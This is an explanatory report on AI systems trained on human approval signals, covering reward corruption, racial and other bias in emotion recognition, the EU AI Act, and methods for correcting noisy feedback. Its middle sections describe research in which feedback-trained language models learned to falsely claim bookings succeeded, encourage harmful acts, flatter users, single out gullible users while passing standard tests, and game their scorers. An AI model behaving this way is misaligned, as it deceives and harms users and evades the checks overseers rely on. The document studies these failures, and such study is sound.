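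Choosing less greedily also helped. A *quantilising* agent explores every state, then picks at random among those whose observed reward is above a threshold. With four good tiles, its observed reward was about the same as the Q-learning agent's, and its true reward was up to 0.77. Its average true reward never exceeded 0.38 when there was only one good tile, because it was then as likely to choose the corrupt tile as the good one.

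The tutoring robot could use the same method by picking at random among all the styles with a recorded approval of at least 75 per cent. Correctly read styles would outnumber misread ones by about ten to one, and true approval would average 75 per cent, higher than in any row of the table.

### Three ways to get an undeserved smile

A system optimised for smiles can exploit the recogniser's errors, make people smile without satisfying them, or change people so that they approve more easily. Better recognition prevents only some of these failures, so they need different remedies.

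| Failure | How the tutoring robot might do it | Would perfect recognition of smiles prevent it? | Would perfect knowledge of the child's satisfaction prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling the recogniser | It turns the child towards a lamp, and a shadow makes her mouth look curved | Yes | Yes |
| Producing the display without the satisfaction | It tells jokes during a confusing explanation | No | Yes |
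| Changing the person | It praises easy work until she no longer wants to try anything harder | No | No |

The molecular smileys would fool a recogniser, while the permanently wired faces would be real human smiles without the satisfaction.

*Fooling the recogniser* can be mundane. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a system trained by reinforcement learning to name the emotions in a video. The scoring method ignored synonyms, so extra words carried no penalty and gave the system more chances to match the right answer. It learned to write long answers full of emotion words, and the researchers had to add a penalty for length. This system exploited the scoring of its answers rather than a person's expression, but a robot could exploit a smile detector in much the same way.

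*Changing the person* is the hardest failure to rule out, since the approval is real by the time the system measures it. In 2014 Hibbard proposed judging possible futures by the values people hold now, using a detailed model of those people, so that an agent would gain nothing by making them easier to please later. He recognised that people's values would change, and that nobody would want machines to enforce the prejudices of past centuries, so he had the agent relearn the values from time to time. Each update would include any changes the agent had caused by accident.

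A tutor has a further difficulty because it is supposed to change the child. If she begins to smile at work she used to dislike, good teaching may have led her to enjoy it, or she may have come to expect less. Her smile alone would not show which had happened.

### Language models trained on users' approval

The best evidence about strong optimisation for approval comes from language models, which learn from ratings and text, not faces. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. After each round of conversations, training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and the updated model started the next round.

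The model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds:

- When a booking failed, users gave poor ratings if the model mentioned the error, which they could not see for themselves. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
- Some users told it, as a therapist, that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. They rewarded encouragement, and it learned to encourage them.
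- Others were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead.
- It also learned to agree strongly with users' political opinions, however extreme.

The false booking won approval by changing what the user believed, and the advice about smoking did so by changing what the user did. In the therapy conversations, the users were sincerely pleased with advice that harmed them. A system that read the users' faces perfectly would have rewarded the model in all of these cases.

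Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy experiment so that only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions, even when the descriptions didn't say they were gullible, and behaved properly with almost everyone else. The search had found a small group whose ratings were a bad guide, much as the robot's search found a few misread styles. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model scored the same as before training.

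Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

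The weakness of this work is that all the ratings came from simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour. They also acknowledge that the advice scenario is unrealistic. The experiments show what training does if some people give such ratings, but not how many people would. Williams and colleagues do cite a separate study, by Wen and others, in which training on feedback led models to mislead human judges about factual and coding questions.

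A related failure occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment, and it published no comparison isolating the effect of the ratings.

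OpenAI missed the problem before releasing the model. The model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went with the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial relied on ratings, preferences and usage, so it was a poor way to detect a model that had become too good at winning approval.

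In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help with flattery that people come to regret, but not with flattery they have come to depend on. Rewarding satisfaction over months could also reward a system for changing its users.

Newer work suggests that users can't be relied on to notice flattery. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 people worked on problems with a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. Only seven noticed a difference and described it in terms related to sycophancy, such as agreeableness. One participant who did worse with the sycophantic chatbot blamed their own uninformed questions. Participants still felt they had improved more with the less sycophantic chatbot, so their reactions contained some useful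 information even though most couldn't identify the fault.

Suspicion may not protect users either. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who reasons perfectly and knows that a chatbot may be sycophantic, but doesn't know how sycophantic it is. On average the user learns this roughly, yet can still spiral into false beliefs. A user can quickly detect an extremely sycophantic chatbot and grow sceptical, so milder sycophancy may be harder to resist. This is a mathematical result about an ideal reasoner, and real people may do better or worse.

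### From ratings to faces and voices

There is almost nothing to misread in a thumbs-up, whereas a system optimised on faces and voices could exploit its own misreadings as well as everything that Williams and colleagues' model exploited. It could also elicit the signal more easily, because a joke can make someone smile in a second, even if they are about to give the lesson a bad rating.

Expressions would also provide more information about each person. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid raters who judge its answers, so it can exploit only the weaknesses that raters share. A system that watched one user's face for months could learn her particular weaknesses. But her face might also reveal doubts she would leave out of a rating, though not if the system falsely told her a booking had gone through and she believed it.

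None of the experiments with real faces, including those with the Mario agents and the taxi, came close to optimisation this strong. With optimisation as weak as theirs, a better search would mostly help, as in the first two rows of the table. The dialogue models trained on a simulated user's emotions are at greater risk, because they can try many replies and the simulator can rate them all. They closely resemble the experiments by Williams and colleagues, but use an emotion score instead of a thumb rating.

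Voice assistants that use tone only as input avoid this kind of selection, but their makers could still introduce it without reinforcement learning. A company that tests two versions of an assistant and keeps the one whose users sound happier is selecting for happy-sounding voices, and each further test could keep a version that scores well for the wrong reason.

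## Who is harmed when emotions are misread, and what does the law forbid?

A company might use software to detect which version of an assistant makes its users sound happier, and keep that version. If the software often misses happiness in one group, that group has less influence on which version the company keeps.

The tutoring robot could favour some children in the same way. Suppose it reads half of a class well, with e+ and e− both at 0.1. In the other half it mistakes approval for disapproval more often, with e+ at 0.3. Explanation A appeals to 80 per cent of the well-read half and 40 per cent of the badly read half, while explanation B appeals to 40 and 80 per cent. The class as a whole likes the two equally, but the robot records these rates of approval:

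A: (0.74 + 0.34) / 2 = 0.54

B: (0.42 + 0.58) / 2 = 0.50

It settles on A, which most of the badly read children dislike. Its records show 46 per cent approval from the badly read children and 58 per cent from the others, although both halves liked 60 per cent of what they saw. A teacher reading these records might conclude that the badly read children were harder to please.

### Smiling players whom software called angry

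The best-known evidence of unequal readings is Rhue's (2018) *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, which compared how two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, rated 400 official portraits of NBA players from the 2016–17 season. Rhue used these portraits because the players were similar in age, sex, clothing and fitness, and all looked at the camera.

On average, Face++ rated Black players twice as angry as White players, and Microsoft's service rated them three times as contemptuous. In The Conversation's *Emotion reading tech fails the racial bias test*, Rhue compares Darren Collison, who is Black, with Gordon Hayward, who is White. Face++ gave them almost the same score for smiling, 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100, but rated Collison 39 per cent happy and 27 per cent angry, and Hayward 60 per cent happy and 0.1 per cent angry.

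Face++ rated Black players angrier than White players even when they smiled equally. Microsoft's service rated Black players more contemptuous only when their expressions were ambiguous, and the gap disappeared as the smiles widened.

Nobody asked the players how they felt, so the study shows unequal treatment of similar pictures but not which ratings were right. The smile scores in the Collison example came from Face++ itself, which may misjudge smiles too. Still, it is hard to think of a good reason for Face++ to rate one smiling man 200 times as angry as another.

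Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would withdraw emotion recognition from its Face service. It cited privacy concerns, the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are, and doubts about whether the readings were reliable across regions and groups.

### Later audits

Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, tested two research models on FairFace, a large collection of photographs in which observers have labelled each person's race. They sampled faces that the models had labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous, and counted how many were actually smiling or neutral.

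| Observed race | Smiling | Neutral | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23% | 33% | 56% |
| Latino | 30% | 43% | 73% |
| Southeast Asian | 38% | 42% | 79% |
| East Asian | 36% | 48% | 83% |
| Black | 33% | 51% | 84% |
| Indian | 35% | 54% | 89% |

So about five in six of the negative labels on Black faces went to someone who was smiling or showing no expression, compared with just over half for White faces. These are shares of the negative labels, not error rates. If the Black people in FairFace scowl less often than the White people, a larger share of their negative labels would be wrong even if the model were unbiased. Khan and Stinson assume that they don't scowl less often. They also found that only 4 per cent of the training images they sampled showed people with the darkest skin.

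Multimodal language models have a related fault. Kamruzzaman, Cercas Curry and colleagues (*Seeing Race, Feeling Bias*, 2025) asked four openly available models what a person would mainly feel in each of 2,100 situations, such as learning that a friend had spread rumours about them. Some prompts named the person's race, some included a photograph of a neutral face, and some did both. When the prompt named the race, the models answered "anger" 39 per cent more often for Black people than for Asian people. The differences were smaller when the models had only a photograph, although they could identify race from 77 per cent of the photographs.

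None of those faces expressed anything, so the experiment measured the models' assumptions about what people feel, not how they read expressions. Those assumptions still affect such readings, because the chance that a scowl means anger depends on how likely anger was beforehand. A model that treats anger as more likely in Black people will label more of their ambiguous faces as angry.

*Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (Hallmen, Kampa and André, October 2026) tested five recognisers on photographs of children and found that they were about equally accurate for Black and White children, at 60 and 61 per cent. Accuracy was lowest for South Asian children, at 53 per cent, but there were only ten of them. These results differ from Khan and Stinson's. Both audits included a model of the same general design trained on the same dataset, so the difference probably has more to do with the photographs and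 the measures than with better software. Children can also be harmed unequally even when a recogniser is equally accurate for all of them. If it mistakes one child's sadness for fear and another's for anger, it is wrong about both, but it makes only the second child look like a troublemaker.

Software that reads emotion from text can also be racially biased. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) studied tweets in African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and idioms. "You're a fool" may be an insult in one community and banter in another, so for tweets with many features of the dialect, only African American annotators who spoke it decided what emotion was present. Among tweets without anger, SpanEmo, a popular text model, wrongly found it in 25 per cent of those in general American English and 60 per cent of those in the dialect.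 The exact figures are uncertain because only three annotators spoke the dialect and the tweets date from 2010 to 2014, but the gap is very large. Profanity also swayed annotators from outside the community more than those within it, which suggests one way a model could learn the error from human labels.

### Children, older people and speakers of other languages

The more important result from Hallmen and colleagues for the tutoring robot is that all five recognisers did badly on children in general. Developers had trained them almost entirely on adults. The recognisers scored 66 to 96 per cent on posed studio portraits, but only 49 to 64 per cent on a more natural set. Within that set, they got 69 per cent of closed-mouth faces right and 46 per cent of open-mouth faces, partly because they classified dropped jaws as surprise. Some of this gap arose because children posed different emotions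 with their mouths open than with them closed, but 10 to 21 points remained after allowing for that. The gap matters for a tutoring robot because a child answering a question has her mouth open much of the time.

On one set of videos of children's spontaneous reactions, the five scored between 30 and 42 per cent, while always answering "happy" would have scored 34 per cent.

Researchers know less about older people, because few datasets include them. *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (2025) cites a review in which only five of 92 speech datasets included anyone aged 65 or over. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) examined a huge collection of web images and found weak associations between age and emotion, with anger and disgust rarer than expected among people under 30. But software assigned the emotions, so the pattern may come partly from the software. Neither result shows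 how often software misreads older people's emotions.

*ERM-MinMaxGAP* (2026) compared models that recognise emotion in speech and found that English was generally the easiest language and Japanese the hardest. Giving a model more than one channel often raised its accuracy but sometimes widened the gap between men and women, so a change that reduces errors overall may also make the model less fair.

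### Autistic and deaf people

*Mismatching Expressions* compared the faces of autistic and non-autistic people as they expressed anger, happiness and sadness. Some parts of the autistic participants' faces moved more, while others moved less or with jerkier motion, and the pattern changed with the emotion and with whether they were speaking. No single correction, such as a lower threshold for a smile, would therefore adapt a recogniser trained on non-autistic faces to autistic people.

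*I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025) reviews work on how such software might misjudge autistic people. Voice analysis may label their speech monotonous, and hiring software may treat a lack of eye contact as a lack of confidence. These are good reasons to expect errors, but not evidence of how often a given system makes them.

Systems can misread both the signing and the speech of deaf people. In American Sign Language, raised eyebrows mark a yes-or-no question, and a recogniser could take them for surprise. When deaf people speak, errors often begin in the transcript. A study cited in a US discrimination complaint found that speech recognition got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, and anything a system infers from those words is based on the errors.

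### Hiring and monitoring at work

That complaint, the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), concerns a Deaf Pawnee woman, D.K., who had worked for the software company Intuit for several tax seasons. According to the complaint, she earned bonuses every year and her manager encouraged her to apply for promotion. Intuit asked her to record a video interview on a platform made by HireVue, a hiring technology company. She asked for a human captioner, but Intuit told her the software had subtitles. She found no way to turn them on and had to rely on her browser's automatic captions. Intuit rejected her in August 2024, and she later received feedback advising her to "practice active listening."

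The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argues that HireVue's software was likely to transcribe her speech badly and then score her on the transcript. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that the complaint was "entirely without merit" and that Intuit had not used a HireVue AI assessment. Intuit also called the allegations meritless and said it offers reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

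The two sides therefore disagree about whether AI scored the interview. D.K. inferred that it had from the address and generic wording of the feedback email, since applicants cannot see how interviews are scored. Courts may not resolve such questions. Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy (2026) report in *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* that employers can defeat a discrimination claim without a court deciding whether they used AI.

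The complaint is about speech recognition and scoring, not emotion recognition. HireVue once analysed applicants' faces, but it announced in January 2021 that it had stopped because the analysis added little to what it could learn from their words. A company representative has since told USA Today, in an article carried by Money Talks News' *It's a 'Paradox'*, that HireVue's evaluations use only the candidate's answers. Ending the facial analysis does not remove errors in how the system processes speech.

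D.K.'s complaint says that in her earlier job, Intuit software monitored how closely she followed a script on customer calls. The software misheard her and wrongly reported that she was departing from the script. Her supervisors told her that nobody could fix the measure, and moved her from calls to text chat.

Software that monitors call-centre workers' voices for anger could do similar damage through small errors that add up. Suppose two agents never lose their tempers and each take 1,000 calls a month. If the software wrongly flags anger in 5 per cent of one agent's calls and 15 per cent of the other's, their manager sees 50 calls marked as angry for one and 150 for the other.

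In October 2026 the ACLU (2026) filed another complaint, this time about Emotify, a Criteria Corporation test that measures applicants' own ability to read faces by asking them to match facial expressions to emotions. The ACLU argues that the test closely resembles clinical tests for autism and may screen out qualified autistic people. The test also assumes that each face has a right answer, which psychologists dispute.

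### Missed and imagined distress

A voice assistant or companion can fail a distressed user by missing the distress, or bother a contented one by detecting distress that isn't there. There is good evidence that AI systems make the underlying errors. In the experiment with actors' gestures, none of the Gemini models recognised "hurt", and SpanEmo detected anger in most of the calm tweets written in African American English. These results come from acted clips and old tweets, not from people confiding in a companion, so the fear that a companion will miss someone's despair is reasonable but still mostly unconfirmed.

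False alarms would probably be more common than missed distress, because serious distress is rare. Suppose that ten in 1,000 conversations involve it, and that a detector catches 80 per cent of these and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the rest. It raises about 58 alarms, of which only eight are real, and misses two people who need help. Making it more sensitive would find those two but also raise many more false alarms.

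Whether this is acceptable depends on what the assistant does after an alarm. If it asks "Are you all right?", eight useful questions easily justify 50 unnecessary ones. If it contacts a relative or the police, 50 mistakes could do real harm, and a biased detector would make more of them about some groups than others.

### What accuracy would not cure

If a recogniser made no mistakes with anyone, the unequal errors would disappear, but software would still assess a call-centre worker's mood throughout every shift. Accuracy would make this worse in one respect, because she can now hide her irritation behind a polite smile, and a perfect recogniser would detect it anyway.

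Even an accurate system would not remove the work of seeming cheerful. In Smith Brain Trust (2022), Rhue described research suggesting that African Americans often have to exaggerate positive emotions before others see them as equally positive. A sales assistant might have to be exceptionally friendly just to seem pleasant. Microsoft's service would have had the same effect on the basketball players, since a Black player could avoid being rated as more contemptuous only by smiling more widely. Fixing the bias would make the burden equal, but everybody would still have to smile if their employer rewarded it.

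### The case for the technology

Some autistic people want help with reading faces. *Improving Inclusivity for Emotion Recognition Based on Face Tracking* (Ellenberg and Krug, 2025) describes augmented-reality systems that show the wearer a simple emoji for another person's expression, or cover the face with one. The user chooses the software and can ignore it. When Microsoft withdrew emotion recognition from general sale, it kept the capability for accessibility products such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people. But the person whose face the camera reads may not have agreed to it, and the emoji can be wrong.

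Software that detects fatigue in a pilot or driver could prevent a crash. Fatigue is also an easier target than anger in one way, because a safety system only has to detect whether the person can still do the job, not what they think of it. In health care, researchers use face reading to screen for developmental and emotional conditions. The results from Hallmen and colleagues give reason for caution about doing this with children.

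A more general defence of the software is that people misread faces too. Khan and Stinson cite research in which adults were more likely to see Black children as angry than White children. An employer who replaces biased software with a biased manager gains nothing, and it is easier to test software on 400 photographs than to test a manager. But a manager's errors affect one office. Kathleen Creel, a co-author of a 2026 study of hiring software, told USA Today that part of the danger is that algorithms repeat the same mistakes, which would leave a rejected applicant with nowhere else to apply.

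### What the EU bans

The European Union's 2024 AI Act defines an *emotion recognition system* in Article 3(39) as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data result from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a voice. The Act's introductory notes, called recitals, list emotions including anger, amusement and satisfaction. They exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue. They also exclude detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion.

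Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act, as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, bans AI systems that infer emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

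Recital 44 justifies the ban by citing serious concerns about the scientific basis of these systems, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even from one moment to the next. It lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same three problems that Barrett and colleagues found in the research on faces. It also cites the power that employers and schools have over the people they monitor, a reason that would still apply however much the software improved.

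In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on interpreting the ban. They are not legally binding, as a Commission official pointed out in BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*, so courts could read the law differently.

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act doesn't mention biometric data, so a literal reader could think its ban covers inferring emotion from text alone. The Commission's guidelines limit the ban to emotion inferred from biometric data, which excludes text, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*. An employer could therefore run SpanEmo on its workers' messages without breaking this ban, even though the model has a false-anger rate of 60 per cent on one dialect. HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the ban does cover emotion inferred from keystrokes,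 since a person's typing rhythm is biometric.

Sources disagree on whether the EU AI Act's ban covers intentions, which appear in the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system but not in the ban itself. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* suggests that the ban leaves them out. Freshfields, a law firm, cites paragraph 245 of the European Commission's guidelines for the opposite reading, which is the Commission's stated view.

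The table applies these rules to several systems. The rows about the robot and the typed answers are inferences from the text and the guidelines' examples.

| System | Banned? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A school's tutoring robot treats a child's frown as dissatisfaction | Yes | It infers an emotion from a face in an education institution |
| A family uses the same robot at home | Probably not | The guidelines allow emotion detection in an online language course outside an institution |
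| A school program infers frustration from the words of typed answers | No | The words are not biometric data |
| A call centre tracks its workers' voices for anger | Yes | It is a workplace |
| A call centre tracks its customers' voices | No | The customers don't work there |
| An airline's software detects a pilot's fatigue | No | Fatigue is not an emotion under the Act |

The designer of the school robot would have a weak defence in saying that it only turns facial movements into a reward and never labels an emotion. The reward is useful only as an estimate of the child's approval, and the Act lists satisfaction as an emotion. A network like the one that taught the simulated taxi would be a harder case, because it estimated what an *event* was worth to the viewer.

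### Permitted systems and the delay

The Act classes most emotion recognition outside the ban as high-risk. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document and log how the systems work, provide for human oversight, and reach a suitable level of accuracy. They must also use data that represent the people the system is meant for, and check the data for bias. Article 50 requires anyone who uses an emotion recognition system to tell the people exposed to it, except in some criminal investigations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that data protection law also applies, so a system that falls outside the ban can still be illegal.

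The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus delays them until 2 December 2027 for biometric systems, according to Biometric Update's *EU pushes AI Act deadlines for high-risk systems, including biometrics*. The European Parliament approved the package in June 2026. The ban on emotion recognition at work and in education stayed in force. Article 50's labelling duties kept their start date of 2 August 2026, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*.

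In December 2026, a call centre that analyses its customers' voices has to tell them, but the software's maker doesn't yet have to meet the Act's rules on biased data, and may never have to. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, explains that the duties don't apply to systems already on the market before the start date unless their makers significantly change them or intend them for public authorities. Critics told Soares that this gives companies a reason to release risky systems early. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also criticises the delay, but because the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the omnibus only postponed the problem.

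### The United States and Britain

American law mostly regulates discrimination by these tools, not emotion reading itself. According to HR Dive's account of the Intuit case, employers are liable under federal law if AI disproportionately excludes a protected group or screens people out because of a disability, even when another company built the tool. The federal agency that enforces these rules has withdrawn its guidance on AI. New York City requires employers to audit automated hiring tools and to notify candidates before using them.

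An emotion recogniser that was equally accurate for every group would be much easier to defend in an American discrimination case, but a European employer still could not use it to monitor its staff's moods.

Britain relies mainly on data protection law. In October 2022 its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned organisations that emotion analysis risked discrimination, and said it had not yet seen such technology develop in a way that met data protection requirements.

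## How can a system allow for cues it may have misread?

If a robot's designers know how often it misreads people, they can adjust its rewards so that the errors cancel out on average. They can also keep some errors out of the rewards, for instance by having the robot ask a child what her frown meant.

### Correcting rewards by arithmetic

Wang and colleagues replace each observed reward with a *surrogate reward*. When the rewards are +1 and −1, their formula amounts to reversing the two distortions described earlier. It subtracts the constant, e− − e+, and divides by the multiplier:

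surrogate reward = (observed reward − (e− − e+)) / (1 − e+ − e−)

Suppose that e+ is 0.2 and e− is 0.3. The constant is 0.1 and the multiplier is 0.5, so an observed +1 becomes 1.8 and an observed −1 becomes −2.2. The averages then come out right:

when the child approves: (0.8 × 1.8) + (0.2 × −2.2) = +1

when she disapproves: (0.3 × 1.8) + (0.7 × −2.2) = −1

The correction matters most when a system controls how many rewards it collects. For example, the robot kept a lesson going too long because it received an average reward of +0.15 a turn, although the child's true reactions averaged −0.3. Its error rates were 0.1 and 0.4, so with the correction its average surrogate reward would be (0.15 − 0.3) / 0.5 = −0.3, and it would end the lesson. But the correction does not change which of two explanations scores higher if both have the same error rates.

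Wang and colleagues' results for CartPole fit this account. In CartPole, an agent earns +1 for every step that it keeps a pole balanced, up to 200. They changed some of these rewards to −1. At a noise level of 0.7, five learning methods scored between 12 and 57 without the correction and between 87 and 195 with it. If that level means that 70 per cent of the rewards had the wrong sign, each extra step earned −0.4 on average, so the uncorrected agents collected the most reward by letting the pole fall.

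However, surrogate rewards vary more than true ones. If a child likes half of the explanations, her true rewards have a variance of 1, while the surrogate rewards in the first example have a variance of about 4. The robot therefore still needs about four times as much data as one that makes no errors. When both error rates are 0.45, the surrogate rewards are +10 and −10, and a few unlucky readings can undo much of what the robot has learned. Wang and colleagues suggest blending the surrogate with the observed reward, which makes learning steadier but leaves some of the bias.

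The designers also need to know the error rates. Wang and colleagues' method can estimate them by treating the most common reading of each action as the truth and all other readings as errors. This works in a game where the same move always earns the same reward, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it fails when the true reward varies. If 60 per cent of children like an explanation and the robot reads every child correctly, the method would still count the other 40 per cent as misread.

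In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems, using a simple program to check the answers. The program sometimes rejected correct answers because of their format. To estimate the error rate, they sent a random sample of the rejected answers to a second checker, and they used the estimate to correct the training. One small model then averaged 33.7 per cent on six tests, compared with 31.6 per cent without the correction.

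In a separate experiment, they found that overestimating the error rates did more harm than underestimating them, because the surrogate formula then divides by too small a number. They also point out that many training methods rescale the rewards within each group of answers, which cancels a surrogate reward unless the designers apply it after the rescaling.

*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) applies the same idea to another automatic judge, a model that decides whether an agent operating a computer has completed its task. The agent learns from the model's verdicts.

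### Treating a reaction as evidence

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, do not turn feedback into a reward at all. Their method treats each "right" or "wrong" as evidence about whether an action was the best one, and gives it a weight that depends on C, the assumed probability that a piece of feedback is correct. If Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is a good one is

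C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C at 0.7, one approval gives a probability of 70 per cent, and three more approvals than disapprovals give 93 per cent. The agent multiplies the probabilities from feedback by those from its own experience of the task, then rescales the products to add up to 100 per cent. If its experience favours a diagram over repetition by 60 to 40, and feedback favours repetition by 70 to 30, the combined result favours repetition by about 61 to 39.

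If the designers set C too high, the agent commits too soon. If the true figure is 0.7 but they assume 0.9, three net approvals produce a confidence of 99.9 per cent instead of 93. Griffith and colleagues tested wrong values of C in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated teacher who was right 80 per cent of the time and commented on half of the moves. Assuming an accuracy of 55 per cent wasted nearly all the feedback. But assuming 100 per cent made the agents learn faster than assuming the correct figure.

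They warn that overestimating accuracy can still lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare. This is a serious risk for a tutoring robot. If it treats its teacher as infallible, it will rule out a good explanation after one misread frown, and it may not get contrary evidence for a long time.

Using a single value of C also means assuming that the robot misreads approval and disapproval equally often. Suppose that e+ is 0.1 and e− is 0.4, and that the robot sees six smiles and four frowns. With C set at 0.75, the average accuracy, it would calculate a 90 per cent probability that the action was good. With the separate error rates, a smile is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, times as likely after a good action as after a bad one, and a frown is six times as likely after a bad action as after a good one. The odds that the action was good are then 2.25⁶ to 6⁴, a probability of about 9 per cent.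 Designers who know both error rates should therefore use both.

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) tried the method with 26 people, who pressed buttons to judge recorded Pac-Man moves. The researchers assumed the judgements were 70 per cent accurate. On one board, agents averaged 462 points with people's feedback, 444 with a simulated teacher's and 426 with none. The people probably did better because they accepted several ways of winning, whereas the simulated teacher marked down any move that differed from its own strategy.

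Cederborg and colleagues note that the formula treats each judgement as independent, although someone who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it again. This weakness would matter more with faces. If a child smiled politely at the same joke every time, each smile would raise the robot's confidence.

### Learning to spot bad feedback

A system can also learn which feedback looks wrong. *CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) starts with a small set of feedback known to be correct and uses it to train a classifier to predict whether an action deserves approval. When new feedback arrives, the system keeps the items that best match the classifier's predictions, reverses the sign of those that contradict them most, and discards the ones in between. The agent and the classifier both train on the result.

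When 30 per cent of the feedback in CartPole was wrong, this process started with 25 clean examples and raised the share of correct feedback used in training to about 95 per cent. The method beat ordinary learning from feedback in three simulated tasks at error rates of up to 40 per cent, although at 40 per cent it no longer landed a spacecraft reliably. When the starting examples also contained errors, the method worked well at error rates of 10 and 20 per cent but got worse at 30 per cent.

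The advantage was greatest when feedback was limited. With unlimited feedback, the ordinary method also learned CartPole despite 40 per cent errors, but more slowly. A tutoring robot will usually have limited feedback, and it could get the clean examples by asking a few dozen questions. But Li and colleagues used a scripted teacher, told the system the error rate, and made every piece of feedback equally likely to be wrong. They also assumed that each action has one correct rating, which isn't true when the ratings depend on children's tastes.

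The *distributional reward critic* needs less information. Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, train a network to predict how often each level of reward follows an action in a given situation. The agent then learns from the level the network predicts is most likely, rather than from the reward it received. This method scored best, or within 5 per cent of the best, in 44 of 48 tests with simulated robots. A version that had to infer the reward levels did equally well, while the best existing method reached that standard in about a quarter as many tests.

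Those robots' true rewards depended on how they moved, so the most common reading was a sensible guess at them. But children's reactions to the same explanation vary. If the robot reads 62 per cent of reactions to one explanation as approval and 70 per cent of reactions to another, approval is the most common reading of both, so the critic would give each +1.

### When errors depend on the action

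In their basic forms, all these methods assume that the chance of a misreading does not depend on what the system did, which is the assumption most likely to fail with faces. For example, children smiled politely at the robot's joke-filled story even when it had confused them, so the robot wrongly preferred it to the plain demonstration. A surrogate reward based on the average error rates for both explanations (0.15 and 0.3) makes the mistake look larger.

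| Explanation | Average reward observed | Corrected with shared error rates | Corrected with its own error rates | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain demonstration | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Story with jokes | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The arithmetic works if the robot has separate error rates for each explanation. To measure them, it has to find out what a random sample of children, including those who smiled, thought of each explanation.

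A filter could make matters worse. If the clean examples contain no jokes, the classifier may learn from the many polite smiles that jokes deserve approval. It would then treat honest frowns as mistakes and relabel them as approval.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) provide evidence of this weakness in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulated teachers compared pairs of clips showing a robot's movements, and made mistakes that depended on the clips' content. In the main experiments, the agents used RIME, a leading method for filtering out random errors. When 10 per cent of the comparisons were wrong, errors that depended on the clips' content did more damage than random ones in 83 per cent of cases. In the running task, methods with no filter often did better than RIME.

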